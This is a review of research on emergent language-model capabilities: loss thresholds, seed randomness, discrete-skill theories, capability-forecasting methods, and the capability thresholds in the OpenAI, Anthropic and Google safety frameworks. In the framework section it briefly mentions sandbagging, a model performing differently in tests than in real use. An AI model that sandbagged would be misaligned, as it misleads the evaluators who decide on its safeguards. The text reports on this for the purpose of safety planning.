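*Humans and transformer LMs* (2026) found in experiments that models learned linguistic categories in distinct stages. Because the mix of text and the training objective usually stay the same throughout pretraining, the paper argues that the stages must come from a change inside the model.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tested such a cause in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. They tracked how accurately the attention heads inside the model linked each word to the word it depends on, such as "ugly" to "nests" in "ugly nests". They also tracked the model's grammatical ability by giving it pairs of nearly identical sentences and checking whether it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical one.

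Between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, the loss fell steeply. The internal measure jumped at the start of this period, and the grammar scores jumped later in it. The order was the same in all three runs, and the jumps still appeared on continuous metrics. When the researchers added a penalty that stopped the heads from forming these links, the jump in grammatical ability did not occur. This is stronger evidence than the timing alone, because it shows that the ability needed the internal structure.

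The internal measure changed first, but it also changed abruptly, so it gave at most a few thousand steps of warning. It also wouldn't work as a measure of ability, because Chen and colleagues found that across runs with different seeds, models with more of the structure were not better at grammar.

### The loss at which abilities appear

Each of these changes took place within one model, so they don't explain why a large model has an ability that a smaller one lacks. To compare models of different sizes, researchers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of size. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* describes three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, which they trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested about every 43 billion tokens. They also did 28 training runs with smaller models,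 from 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models used the same mix of English and Chinese text, the same tokenizer and the same architecture.

On eight of the twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two sets of school mathematics problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then improved. This threshold was about the same for all four, although they differ in language, subject and answer format.

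Models with equal loss also scored about the same, whether they had reached that loss with more parameters or more text. When the researchers plotted the scores against compute instead, the models no longer fell on one curve, because models can reach the same loss with different amounts of compute. For example, under the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, with the corrected constants, a model with 2.8 billion parameters reaches a loss of 2.2 nats on 300 billion tokens. One with 1.3 billion parameters needs 3 trillion tokens and nearly five times the compute. The formula's loss refers to different text, so this example only illustrates the principle. An ability that appears at a fixed loss can therefore appear at different model sizes and amounts of compute, which is part of the appeal of proposals to define safety thresholds by loss or perplexity.

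On the two exams, the probability of the correct answer also stayed flat until the loss fell to 2.2 nats. The Brier score, on which lower is better, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, which a model scores by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. A model that always answers A with full confidence scores 1.5 on average, so it can halve its score by becoming uncertain, without learning anything about the questions. The researchers suspect that this explains some of the smooth curves in the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. They think only the largest model in that paper beat uniform guessing, though this depends on a guess about how the paper scaled its scores.

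After 2.2 nats, however, the scores climbed gradually. Only the start of the improvement was abrupt, so a developer who tested often enough would still see intermediate scores.

The 2.2-nat figure doesn't transfer to other models, because loss depends on the text and on how each developer splits it into tokens. The researchers tested whether models with equal loss perform equally well in two other families, Llama and Pythia. This mostly held, but they could not check the 2.2-nat level in either family. Pythia's largest model never beat chance on MMLU or the mathematics problems, and Meta had not released the Llama checkpoints they needed. The researchers add that larger models may not have further tipping points of this kind.

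### Repeated runs of the same model

Graphs of emergence usually show one training run per model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* argues that this makes some jumps look like effects of size when they are partly due to luck. The paper describes an addition task for which 200 small models at each size were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40 digits. The runs fell into clusters of success and failure.

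As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the accuracy of those runs. The most common result jumped. A made-up example shows how, with successful runs scoring 90% and failed ones 10%:

| Size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 4 | 60% | 58% | 90% |
| 5 | 90% | 82% | 90% |

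The average rises steadily, even though no model scored 46%. A researcher who trained one model per size would probably see a jump at some size, but with a different set of seeds the jump would occur at another size.

Averages can mislead in the other direction too. In an experiment on turning statements into questions, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80% once a tenth of the training sentences favoured the correct grammatical rule. The average jumped because many runs switched to that rule and reached 80–100%, but it hid the runs that stayed near zero. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some range of sizes, although the successful runs did not get worse.

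Size had one sharp effect. In the addition experiment, no run succeeded with fewer than three layers, or with fewer than two attention heads per layer. Most runs at those minimum sizes still failed, so a graph showing one run per size would place the ability at a larger size than the smallest one that can learn it. If dangerous abilities behave this way, one model's failure on a test doesn't show that models of its size are safe, because another run might have succeeded.

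Training a frontier model 200 times would cost too much, so the evidence on larger models is indirect. The researchers made 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. They randomised the final attention layer and output layer of each copy, then retrained it on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of copies scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. A version with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored around chance or above. The smaller model's copies still fell into two groups when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. However, much of the split reflects whether a copy had relearned to answer in the required format, which is much simpler than learning the knowledge that MMLU tests.

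These copies also complicate the finding that equal loss means equal performance. Their training losses formed a single smooth cluster but their MMLU losses did not, so a developer could not have told from the overall loss which copies had relearned the task. The two results may differ because a benchmark average over thousands of questions, in a fully trained model, evens out much of the luck on individual skills. The Zhipu and Tsinghua team did not test this by training the same model with several random seeds.

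### How a jump in training becomes a jump between sizes

The timing of a jump within a run can determine which finished models have the ability. Suppose four models of increasing size need 500, 350, 250 and 150 billion tokens to learn a skill, and each trains on 300 billion. Only the two larger models will have the skill when training ends. If the timing also varies by chance, some repeated runs at sizes near the boundary will learn the skill and others won't.

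Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found this pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the right number stayed very low, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied from seed to seed, but it came earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never made the jump, while all ten did at each of the two largest sizes.

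To find the cause, the researchers copied the attention weights of 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else required for it. In a separate experiment on an artificial task, they nudged attention towards the right tokens from the start of training, and the long plateau disappeared.

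This is better evidence than grokking because the researchers intervened directly on real language models. But the tasks were simple, the main tests used a single prompt each, and the researchers chose the 16 heads because they had the largest effect. The largest model was less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3 70B.

It is also unclear which abilities should emerge abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the jumps to the difficulty of finding a few relevant tokens in a long text. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) suggests nearly the opposite. Within one training run, features that depended on single words, such as sentiment, became detectable inside the model within 1,000 steps. Others appeared gradually, which the paper attributes to the model having to combine several words. The two papers could both be right, since the first measured the model's answers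 and the second its internal representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that a behaviour can appear suddenly even while the mechanism behind it develops gradually.

### Theories of discrete skills

If models learn in jumps, the smooth fall in overall loss needs explaining. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, or quanta, which it either has or lacks. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) sets out the proposal's assumptions: each skill reduces the loss, models learn the most useful skills first, and how often text requires a skill falls as a power law of the skill's rank in usefulness.

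Suppose text requires skill number k with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.35, and that each missing skill adds the same loss whenever text requires it. A model that has learned the first n skills still pays for all the rest. Adding up their frequencies gives

remaining loss ∝ 1/n^0.35

If the number of skills grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this is the A/N^a term in the scaling law for loss, with almost the same exponent that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted. Multiplying the parameters by ten divides the remaining loss by about 2.2. Learning skill number 10,000 reduces that loss by only 0.0035%, too little for anyone to notice, but a test of that one skill would go from failure to success. A benchmark that requires many skills of different frequencies would improve gradually.

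Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy data. For language models, they automatically grouped a model's predictions by skill and found tentative evidence that skill frequencies roughly follow the required power law. If a skill that is half as common takes twice as long to learn, the theory also predicts how fast loss falls during training, but *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that loss usually falls faster than predicted. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a related theory in which models learn many skills gradually and in parallel. Loss would still fall smoothly, but skills would improve less abruptly, so we can't tell from a smooth loss curve whether skills are discrete.

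Most tasks that matter for safety require several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in a theory of how complex skills emerge, assume that each piece of text draws on a random combination of basic skills. They argue from the scaling laws that competence at combinations improves at about the same rate as competence at the basic skills. This is surprising because there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five skills from 1,000, too many for a model to have seen them all in training. If the theory is right, a developer can't rule out an ability just because the training data contained no examples of it. The result is mathematical and depends on the assumption that text combines skills at random.

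*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned tasks in much the same order, even across families trained on different data. The researchers could also predict how a model's performance on a composite task would develop during training without testing it on that task, by comparing the model's internal representation of the task with its representations of other tasks. The tasks were simple, but similar regularity in frontier models would give developers some idea of which capabilities to expect next, even if the exact timing is random.

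Percolation offers a different explanation, in which gradual accumulation produces a sudden change. When links are added at random between a large number of points, the points form only small clusters while they have fewer than one link each on average. Just above one, a large cluster appears. It contains about 18% of all points at an average of 1.1 links, 58% at 1.5 and 80% at 2. Lubana and colleagues (2024) applied this to small models trained on an artificial language, where the points are things and their properties and the links are the pairings a model has seen. Once enough points are connected, the model can infer pairings that were missing from its training data. They used the analogy to predict how changing the structure of the data would shift when this ability emerges.

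Researchers know every object and property in an artificial language, and how often each pair occurs. Nobody has a list of the skills needed to help with a biological weapon or a network attack, or knows how often those skills appear in the training data. These theories therefore give researchers a reason to expect some jumps, but not a way to predict which ability will jump or when.

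## How well a capability can be forecast before it appears

A developer can try to forecast a model's score on a task without a list of the skills the task requires, usually by testing smaller models, fitting a curve to their results and extrapolating. The forecast's usefulness depends on its error and its reach, which is the ratio of the target model's training compute to that of the largest model used for the fit. If a model's successor uses about eleven times as much training compute, a forecast with a reach of four covers less than one generation.

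Most of the published evidence comes from backtests, in which researchers try to predict an existing large model's score from smaller models. Backtests are easier than real forecasts because researchers can choose the tasks and the curve they fit after seeing the large model's results.

### Extrapolating from small models that sometimes succeed

OpenAI made an early forecast of the real kind. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval before training finished, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. Each model has a pass rate on each problem, which is the share of its attempts that work. The engineers averaged the logarithms of these rates and fitted

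−(mean log pass rate) = α / C^k

where C is training compute and α and k are constants. The fit works only for problems that every model solves at least once, given enough attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very close. The other groups did almost as well, except that GPT-4 scored worse than predicted on the easiest one. The company gave no numerical error.

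It also forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate rather than the benchmark score, which is the average pass rate itself. If a model has a pass rate of 1% on one problem and 100% on another, its score is 50.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 10%. To convert this average into a score, a forecaster also has to know how the pass rates are distributed across the problems.

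In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe another method, which extends the approach Meta used for Llama 3. They first predict task loss, the model's loss on the correct answers to a benchmark's questions, from the number of parameters and training tokens. The formula has the same form as the one Hoffmann and colleagues used. They then use an S-shaped curve to convert task loss into accuracy.

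They fitted both steps to 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, then forecast the performance of two models from the open OLMo 2 family, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. This meant extrapolating about 80-fold for the smaller model and 200-fold for the larger. Across eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger. The forecasts were within 2 points for both models on four of the benchmarks, including MMLU, but were about 17% too low in relative terms on ARC Challenge. Predicting accuracy directly from parameters and tokens, without the intermediate loss, gave average errors of more than 30 points.

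Part of this success comes from the choice of test. Bhagia and colleagues excluded two benchmarks with noisy results. They also scored models by which answer text they assigned the highest probability, instead of asking them to pick a letter, which models can't do until they have several billion parameters. Small models would have scored at chance in the letter format, leaving no trend to extrapolate. Forecasting errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's task loss fluctuated more late in training, so a developer could use these fluctuations to tell beforehand which of its forecasts to distrust.

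A model that writes its own solution has more ways to fail than one that ranks four given answers. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied this harder case with 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 128 from a set of competition problems. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and fitted

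−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

with separate constants for each k. E₀ is the error that more compute cannot remove.

The target of the forecasts was the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters. On GSM8K, forecasts for one attempt or 100 attempts were reliable only when the fit included a model within about 100-fold of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the limit was about 30-fold. Even within 100-fold, the error settled at around 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 2%, the forecast could then be anywhere from 1.4% to 3.0%.

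For a single attempt, the fitted E₀ is about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above e⁻², or about 14%. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K. The two results are compatible because GPT-4 had different training data, including some of GSM8K's training problems. A curve fitted to one training recipe can therefore level off far below what another recipe achieves.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried predicting pass rates from the probability a model assigns to a reference solution. The fitted constants stayed stable over about five orders of magnitude of compute, but the forecasts were no better overall. To use this method for a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would have to forecast that probability as well.

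### Forecasting from models that score zero

These methods need some successes from the small models to fit. Repeated sampling with PassUntil helps when successes are rare. Two other approaches make the task easier until small models can do some of it, then use those results to forecast performance on the original task.

The first is fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that training a model on examples of a task lets it beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than it otherwise would, and that more examples shift this point further. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on varying numbers of examples and recorded the loss at which scores began to rise. Then they fitted

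loss at which improvement starts = k × (log n)^α + c

where n is the number of examples, and extrapolated down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

On all four benchmarks tested, the prediction fell within 0.1 nats of the loss at which larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, began to improve. To measure how far ahead the method could predict, the researchers withheld the small model's later checkpoints. It reached 4.3-fold ahead on MMLU, 3.9-fold on GSM8K, 2.3-fold on a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9-fold on CommonsenseQA.

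A tolerance of 0.1 nats is wide. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' corrected formula, going from 3 to 13 billion parameters on a trillion tokens lowers the loss by about that much and takes more than four times the compute. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its error, measured in compute, were as large as the method's maximum forecasting range. This conversion from loss to compute is rough, though, and several predictions were off by much less than 0.1 nats. The method also predicts only where improvement starts, so a developer would not learn how high the score will go.

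Snell and colleagues made one forecast that they could not check. They estimated that Llama 2 models would start to improve on APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters and solved only 0.16% of the problems.

Forecasts that use hints have reached much further. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave models varying amounts of help with each problem. In one version the model gets the first part of a worked solution, in another it gets the whole solution with some words hidden, and in a third a stronger model that has been given the solution influences the choice of each token. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored almost nothing without it.

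More help raises the score in much the same way as more compute, so the researchers could fit both with a single S-shaped curve and read off the forecast at zero help. Suppose that showing a model another 10% of the solution is worth as much as tripling its compute. A small model that sees half the solution would then score about the same as a model with 3⁵ = 243 times the compute that sees none of it. (The exchange rate is made up, but the fit estimates one from data.)

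The main test used Delphi, a series of open models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The hinted curve, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, predicted the GSM8K score of the largest model, which used 1,000 times as much compute, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models was 13 points too low, and adding models with a tenth of the largest model's compute only reduced the error to 12 points. Across Delphi and several families of post-trained models, on three benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

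The 1,000-fold result depends on favourable conditions. It comes from the version with a stronger model, which must share a tokenizer with the model under test. It also relies on several training runs at most sizes. With one run per size, the average error over different sets of small models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Beyond tenfold, one of the two simpler kinds of hint gave forecasts that were much too low and the other gave forecasts that were much too high, and they did well mainly when averaged. The headline results also leave out families in which every model scored zero, so they are weak evidence about false alarms, in which the curve predicts an ability that never arrives.

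### Using models that other developers have trained

Training a series of small models is expensive. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* instead uses about 100 public models from different families. It summarises each model's benchmark scores as a few measures of general capability, and assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. The paper reports that several emergent abilities follow smooth S-shaped curves that can be predicted from small models, and that scores on simpler benchmarks predict how well GPT-4 and similar models perform as agents. To forecast a model's performance as an agent before training it, a developer would first have to forecast its scores on the simpler benchmarks.

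The link from compute to the summary numbers may be weaker than the method needs. In a similar analysis, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that three such numbers captured about 95% of the variation between models, but only one of them clearly rose with compute.

Their own method estimates the best score developers can expect after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 7,000 models to fit an S-shaped boundary meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

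To see whether such boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the models of one period and tested them on those of the following quarter. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is a loose test, because the share can't exceed the target by more than 2 points, and a fall to 96% means that twice as many models beat the boundary as intended. A boundary that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. They also tested only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods, so the method has been shown to forecast forward in time, but not to extrapolate to new amounts of compute.

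### Forecasting the rest of a training run

A developer can also start the large run and forecast its outcome from the early checkpoints. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this, using 9,504 accuracy curves from 144 public training runs. The network receives a new run's accuracy so far and the probabilities that the model being trained currently gives to 256,000 tokens of text. From the first 20% of a run, it predicts accuracy for the rest, up to five times the amount of training observed.

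The network's average error over 66 classification tasks was 1.99 points. An S-shaped curve fitted to loss had an error of 3.56 points, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. The network also outputs a range for each prediction, and ranges meant to contain 80% of results contained 77.6%. The network's error is low partly because scores in these runs don't vary much. On MMLU, always guessing the average accuracy from the training data would give an error of 3.9 points, compared with the network's 2.0.

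In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave a model an expert's solution to read and recorded statistics at each token, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's five most likely. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the expert's next step, so these proxy metrics can improve while its task score stays at chance. The researchers calculated 80 of these metrics and, for each task, chose the one that extrapolated best within the early checkpoints.

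They tried this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model, fitting curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and testing them at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further on. Across ten multiple-choice benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 points for curves based on the proxy metric, 5.9 for those based on loss and 5.5 for those based on compute. But the proxy metric was the best predictor on only half of the benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it was off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. All the results come from a single run.

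Forecasts like this are useful for safety planning because a warning after the first 6% of a run leaves developers the other 94% to build safeguards or stop. The table lists how far ahead each method has forecast capabilities, along with its error.

| Source | What the forecaster needs | Reach in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Pass rates of smaller models | 1,000-fold | No figure given |
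| Bhagia and colleagues | Task loss and accuracy of 16 small models | 80-fold and 200-fold | 3.8 and 4.2 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Pass rates of smaller models | 100-fold (30-fold for 10,000 attempts) | About 10% of the negative log pass rate for up to 100 attempts |
| Snell and colleagues | Scores of a small model after fine-tuning | 1.9-fold to 4.3-fold | Within 0.1 nats |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues | Scores of small models with hints | 1,000-fold | Under 3 points |
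| Zhang and colleagues | Scores of thousands of released models | None shown | Within 2 points of intended coverage on four of six tasks |
| Hu and colleagues | First 20% of the run | Up to 5-fold | 2.0 points |
| Patel and colleagues | First 6% of the run and expert solutions | 18-fold | 2.4 points |

Both 1,000-fold results are for tasks that are checked automatically, and each comes from a single series of models trained in the same way. Neither shows that a developer could forecast 1,000-fold ahead on a task of its choice.

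### How often scores follow a predictable curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, tested how common predictable scaling is by plotting models' scores against their loss on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 tasks (39%), scores improved along a simple curve as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse as loss fell, changed direction, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose abruptly.

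Forecasts would not necessarily fail for the other 61% of tasks, because the criterion was a close fit to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. The S-shaped curves that Bhagia and colleagues use could describe some of the abrupt rises, though they could not predict them from the flat part alone. The tasks also come from a single study, and none required models to write out solutions, so the 39% may not hold for the tests that matter most for safety.

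The choice of validation data can also change the result. To compare models trained on different text, researchers measure their loss on the same validation data. Lourie and colleagues looked at models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, and tested on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Using the same models and CoQA scores, they found that the RedPajama models did better at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, while the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code.

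Trends also differ between laboratories. The study by Gadre and colleagues shared ten tasks with another study, and scores on three of them scaled differently. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer options per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared in one study but not in the other, because the latter's models covered too narrow a range of losses. A developer therefore can't apply a published curve to its own models. It has to fit the curve using its own data, test format and training recipe, and refit it when any of these change.

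### Post-training, tools and hazardous tasks

Several of these methods forecast the performance of a base model, before post-training. In 2023 this was close to forecasting the performance of the finished product. OpenAI found that GPT-4's base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. The approximation is much worse now that more of the gains come from post-training. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could attain on the hardest problems in a competition mathematics benchmark rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%.

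Those estimates hold parameter count fixed but not compute, so some of the rise comes from longer training and better data. But base models scored far below the post-trained boundary in mathematics and close to it on MMLU-Pro, which suggests post-training accounts for much of the difference. A forecast based on the early models' parameter counts would have missed the change.

Some methods extend to post-trained models, as long as the recipe stays the same. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast larger post-trained models from smaller ones in the same family, and Patel and colleagues extrapolated their metrics to nearly twice the training compute during the post-training of one model. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* reports that it can predict how much models will gain from two existing techniques, writing out their reasoning and taking the most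 common of several answers. A fitted boundary can't be used to predict the gains from a new technique. Zhang and colleagues expect that models would start to exceed the boundary, and that someone would then have to fit it again.

Forecasting is more expensive when tasks are long or require tools. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt by a frontier model at a simulated network attack, in a test from the UK government's AI Security Institute, costs $3,000 to $5,000. At those prices, the 100,000 attempts per task that PassUntil may need would cost $300 million to $500 million. Hints might reduce the cost, since a tester could replay part of a successful attack and let the model continue from there, but the researchers have not tried this. Patel and colleagues have not tested their metrics on agent tasks either.

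The data that forecasts require is also scarce for hazardous tasks. OpenAI's curve excludes problems that a small model never solves. The fine-tuning method needs training examples, often a few hundred of them, and hints and proxy metrics need correct written solutions. To forecast whether a model could help with a biological weapon, a developer would have to produce and store the material it wants to keep out of circulation. Some thresholds also concern how much a model helps a person, and measuring that takes a trial with human participants. Few developers would run such a trial on a series of small models.

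None of these papers reports testing its method on a capability threshold from a developer's framework. Their evidence comes from school and competition mathematics, short programming tasks and general knowledge tests, where researchers can check answers automatically and compare the forecast with the larger model's score. Van Adrichem and colleagues call safety evaluations an especially worthwhile next step for hinting, but do not include any.

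## How developer frameworks tie safeguards to capability levels

A developer could accurately forecast its next model's benchmark score and still not know whether the model will reach a capability threshold. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, someone has to judge whether the test results show the ability the threshold describes, and then decide how to respond.

### From a threat to a decision

The three companies follow much the same steps, and OpenAI's treatment of biology illustrates them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from threat models, which describe how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In one threat model, people with little training use an AI model to make a known biological weapon, and terrorist attacks become more frequent.

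A model reaches OpenAI's matching capability threshold if it can give "novices" (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Staff develop or adopt tests that indicate when a model may have reached this threshold, and run them during development and before release.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI must secure it during development and can't release it until safeguards against misuse reduce the risk enough.

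At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the final decision and then inform the board. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". All three companies therefore judge their own models, although Anthropic invites outside experts to comment in some cases.

OpenAI sets a threshold for a danger only if there is a plausible path to severe harm that did not exist with the tools of 2021, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, and it is possible to build tests that track the danger. The last condition keeps the framework practical, but it excludes dangers that nobody can measure yet, however severe. OpenAI lists several of these separately for research. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. If OpenAI finds sandbagging, staff must use testing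 methods that overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's capabilities.

### The thresholds and what they require

The table compares version 2 of OpenAI's framework (April 2025), version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). A safety case (last column) is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

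| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | High: meaningfully helps novices create known threats. Critical: enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without people | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Higher: replaces the scarce specialists needed to develop new ones | Tracked: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm. Critical: such help adds expected harm on a severe scale |
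| Cyber | High: automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: does this with unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold | Critical: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | High: worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research, or a new model generation in one-fifth of the 2024 time | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed | Acceleration: AI use has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. Automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
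| Before release | Safeguards against misuse for High biology and cyber | Existing protections for biology, kept at least as strong, and a published risk analysis for a significantly more capable model | A review that finds the remaining risk acceptable, with a safety case at critical levels |
| During development | High: security controls. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A duty to delay in some cases, depending on competitors | Security for the model's weights, or a finding that existing security is adequate |
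| Internal use | High cyber: safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use | A published analysis within 30 days if risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly higher than before | A risk review before high-risk uses, for the research and misalignment levels |

These thresholds are defined by words such as "meaningful", "significantly" and "severe", not by benchmark scores. The few numbers they include describe the outside world or the company itself. Anthropic, for example, explains that a well-resourced weapons team might have millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes, and that the scarce specialists might number in the hundreds. A developer could use a benchmark score as evidence that such a team would succeed with the model's help, but it would still have to explain why the score supports that conclusion.

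A threshold's effect depends on its baseline as much as its wording. OpenAI compares its biology threshold with the tools of 2021, Google compares its misuse levels with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic compares its threshold for new weapons with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of completing some dangerous task without AI, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. The fifth model raises the chance to 11%, eleven times the starting point, even though it adds only two points to what its predecessor offered. A fixed baseline keeps a developer from missing a large change that happens in small steps.

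The companies also differ in when they require safeguards. Google's safeguards against misuse apply only when outsiders get access, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with its own staff. At its capability levels for automated AI research, Google extends its review to high-risk internal uses, since the danger may come from the company using the model to build the next one. OpenAI's High threshold for AI research, by contrast, requires only security controls.

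Google and Anthropic both refer to a security scale from RAND, a research institute, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. Google recommends a strengthened level 2 for biology and cyber, level 3 for accelerated AI research and level 4 for its full automation. It accepts a lower level for cyber partly because defenders can use AI too, and because tighter security would slow innovation. Anthropic recommends that the industry meet level 4 for new biological weapons and automated research, but does not promise to do so itself.

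Anthropic's framework sets no level of cyber ability that would by itself call for stronger safeguards, though Anthropic also addresses cyberattacks through its usage policy and other safety work. OpenAI declared its first Critical model, Astra, in the cyber category in September 2026, as described in its *Path to Astra*.

### Thresholds on the rate of AI progress

All three companies treat automated AI research as a special danger because it could make the other dangers arrive sooner. If models improved several times faster, a developer would have less time between tests and less time to build safeguards, even if each ability still improved gradually with scale.

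OpenAI's Critical threshold can be met in either of two ways. The first, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The second, a lagging indicator, is developing a new generation of models in one-fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3, two of its reasoning models, in four weeks instead of about twenty.

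The second condition lags well behind the capability it is meant to detect. If "several months" means twelve weeks, OpenAI would have produced three generations of models by the time it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold, progress that would have taken 60 weeks at the 2024 pace. A safeguard that depended on this condition alone would arrive late, so OpenAI has to rely mostly on the first condition, for which its definition gives no test.

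Anthropic's threshold also has two alternatives. The company would consider it met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons that probably relate to automated research. A footnote explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these amount to a 9-fold gain in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. At double the rate, a year would bring two normal years of progress:

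9 × 9 = 9² = 81

Progress compounds, so the yearly gain becomes 81-fold instead of 18-fold. More generally, if a normal year multiplies effective compute by g, a year at r times the normal rate multiplies it by g^r.

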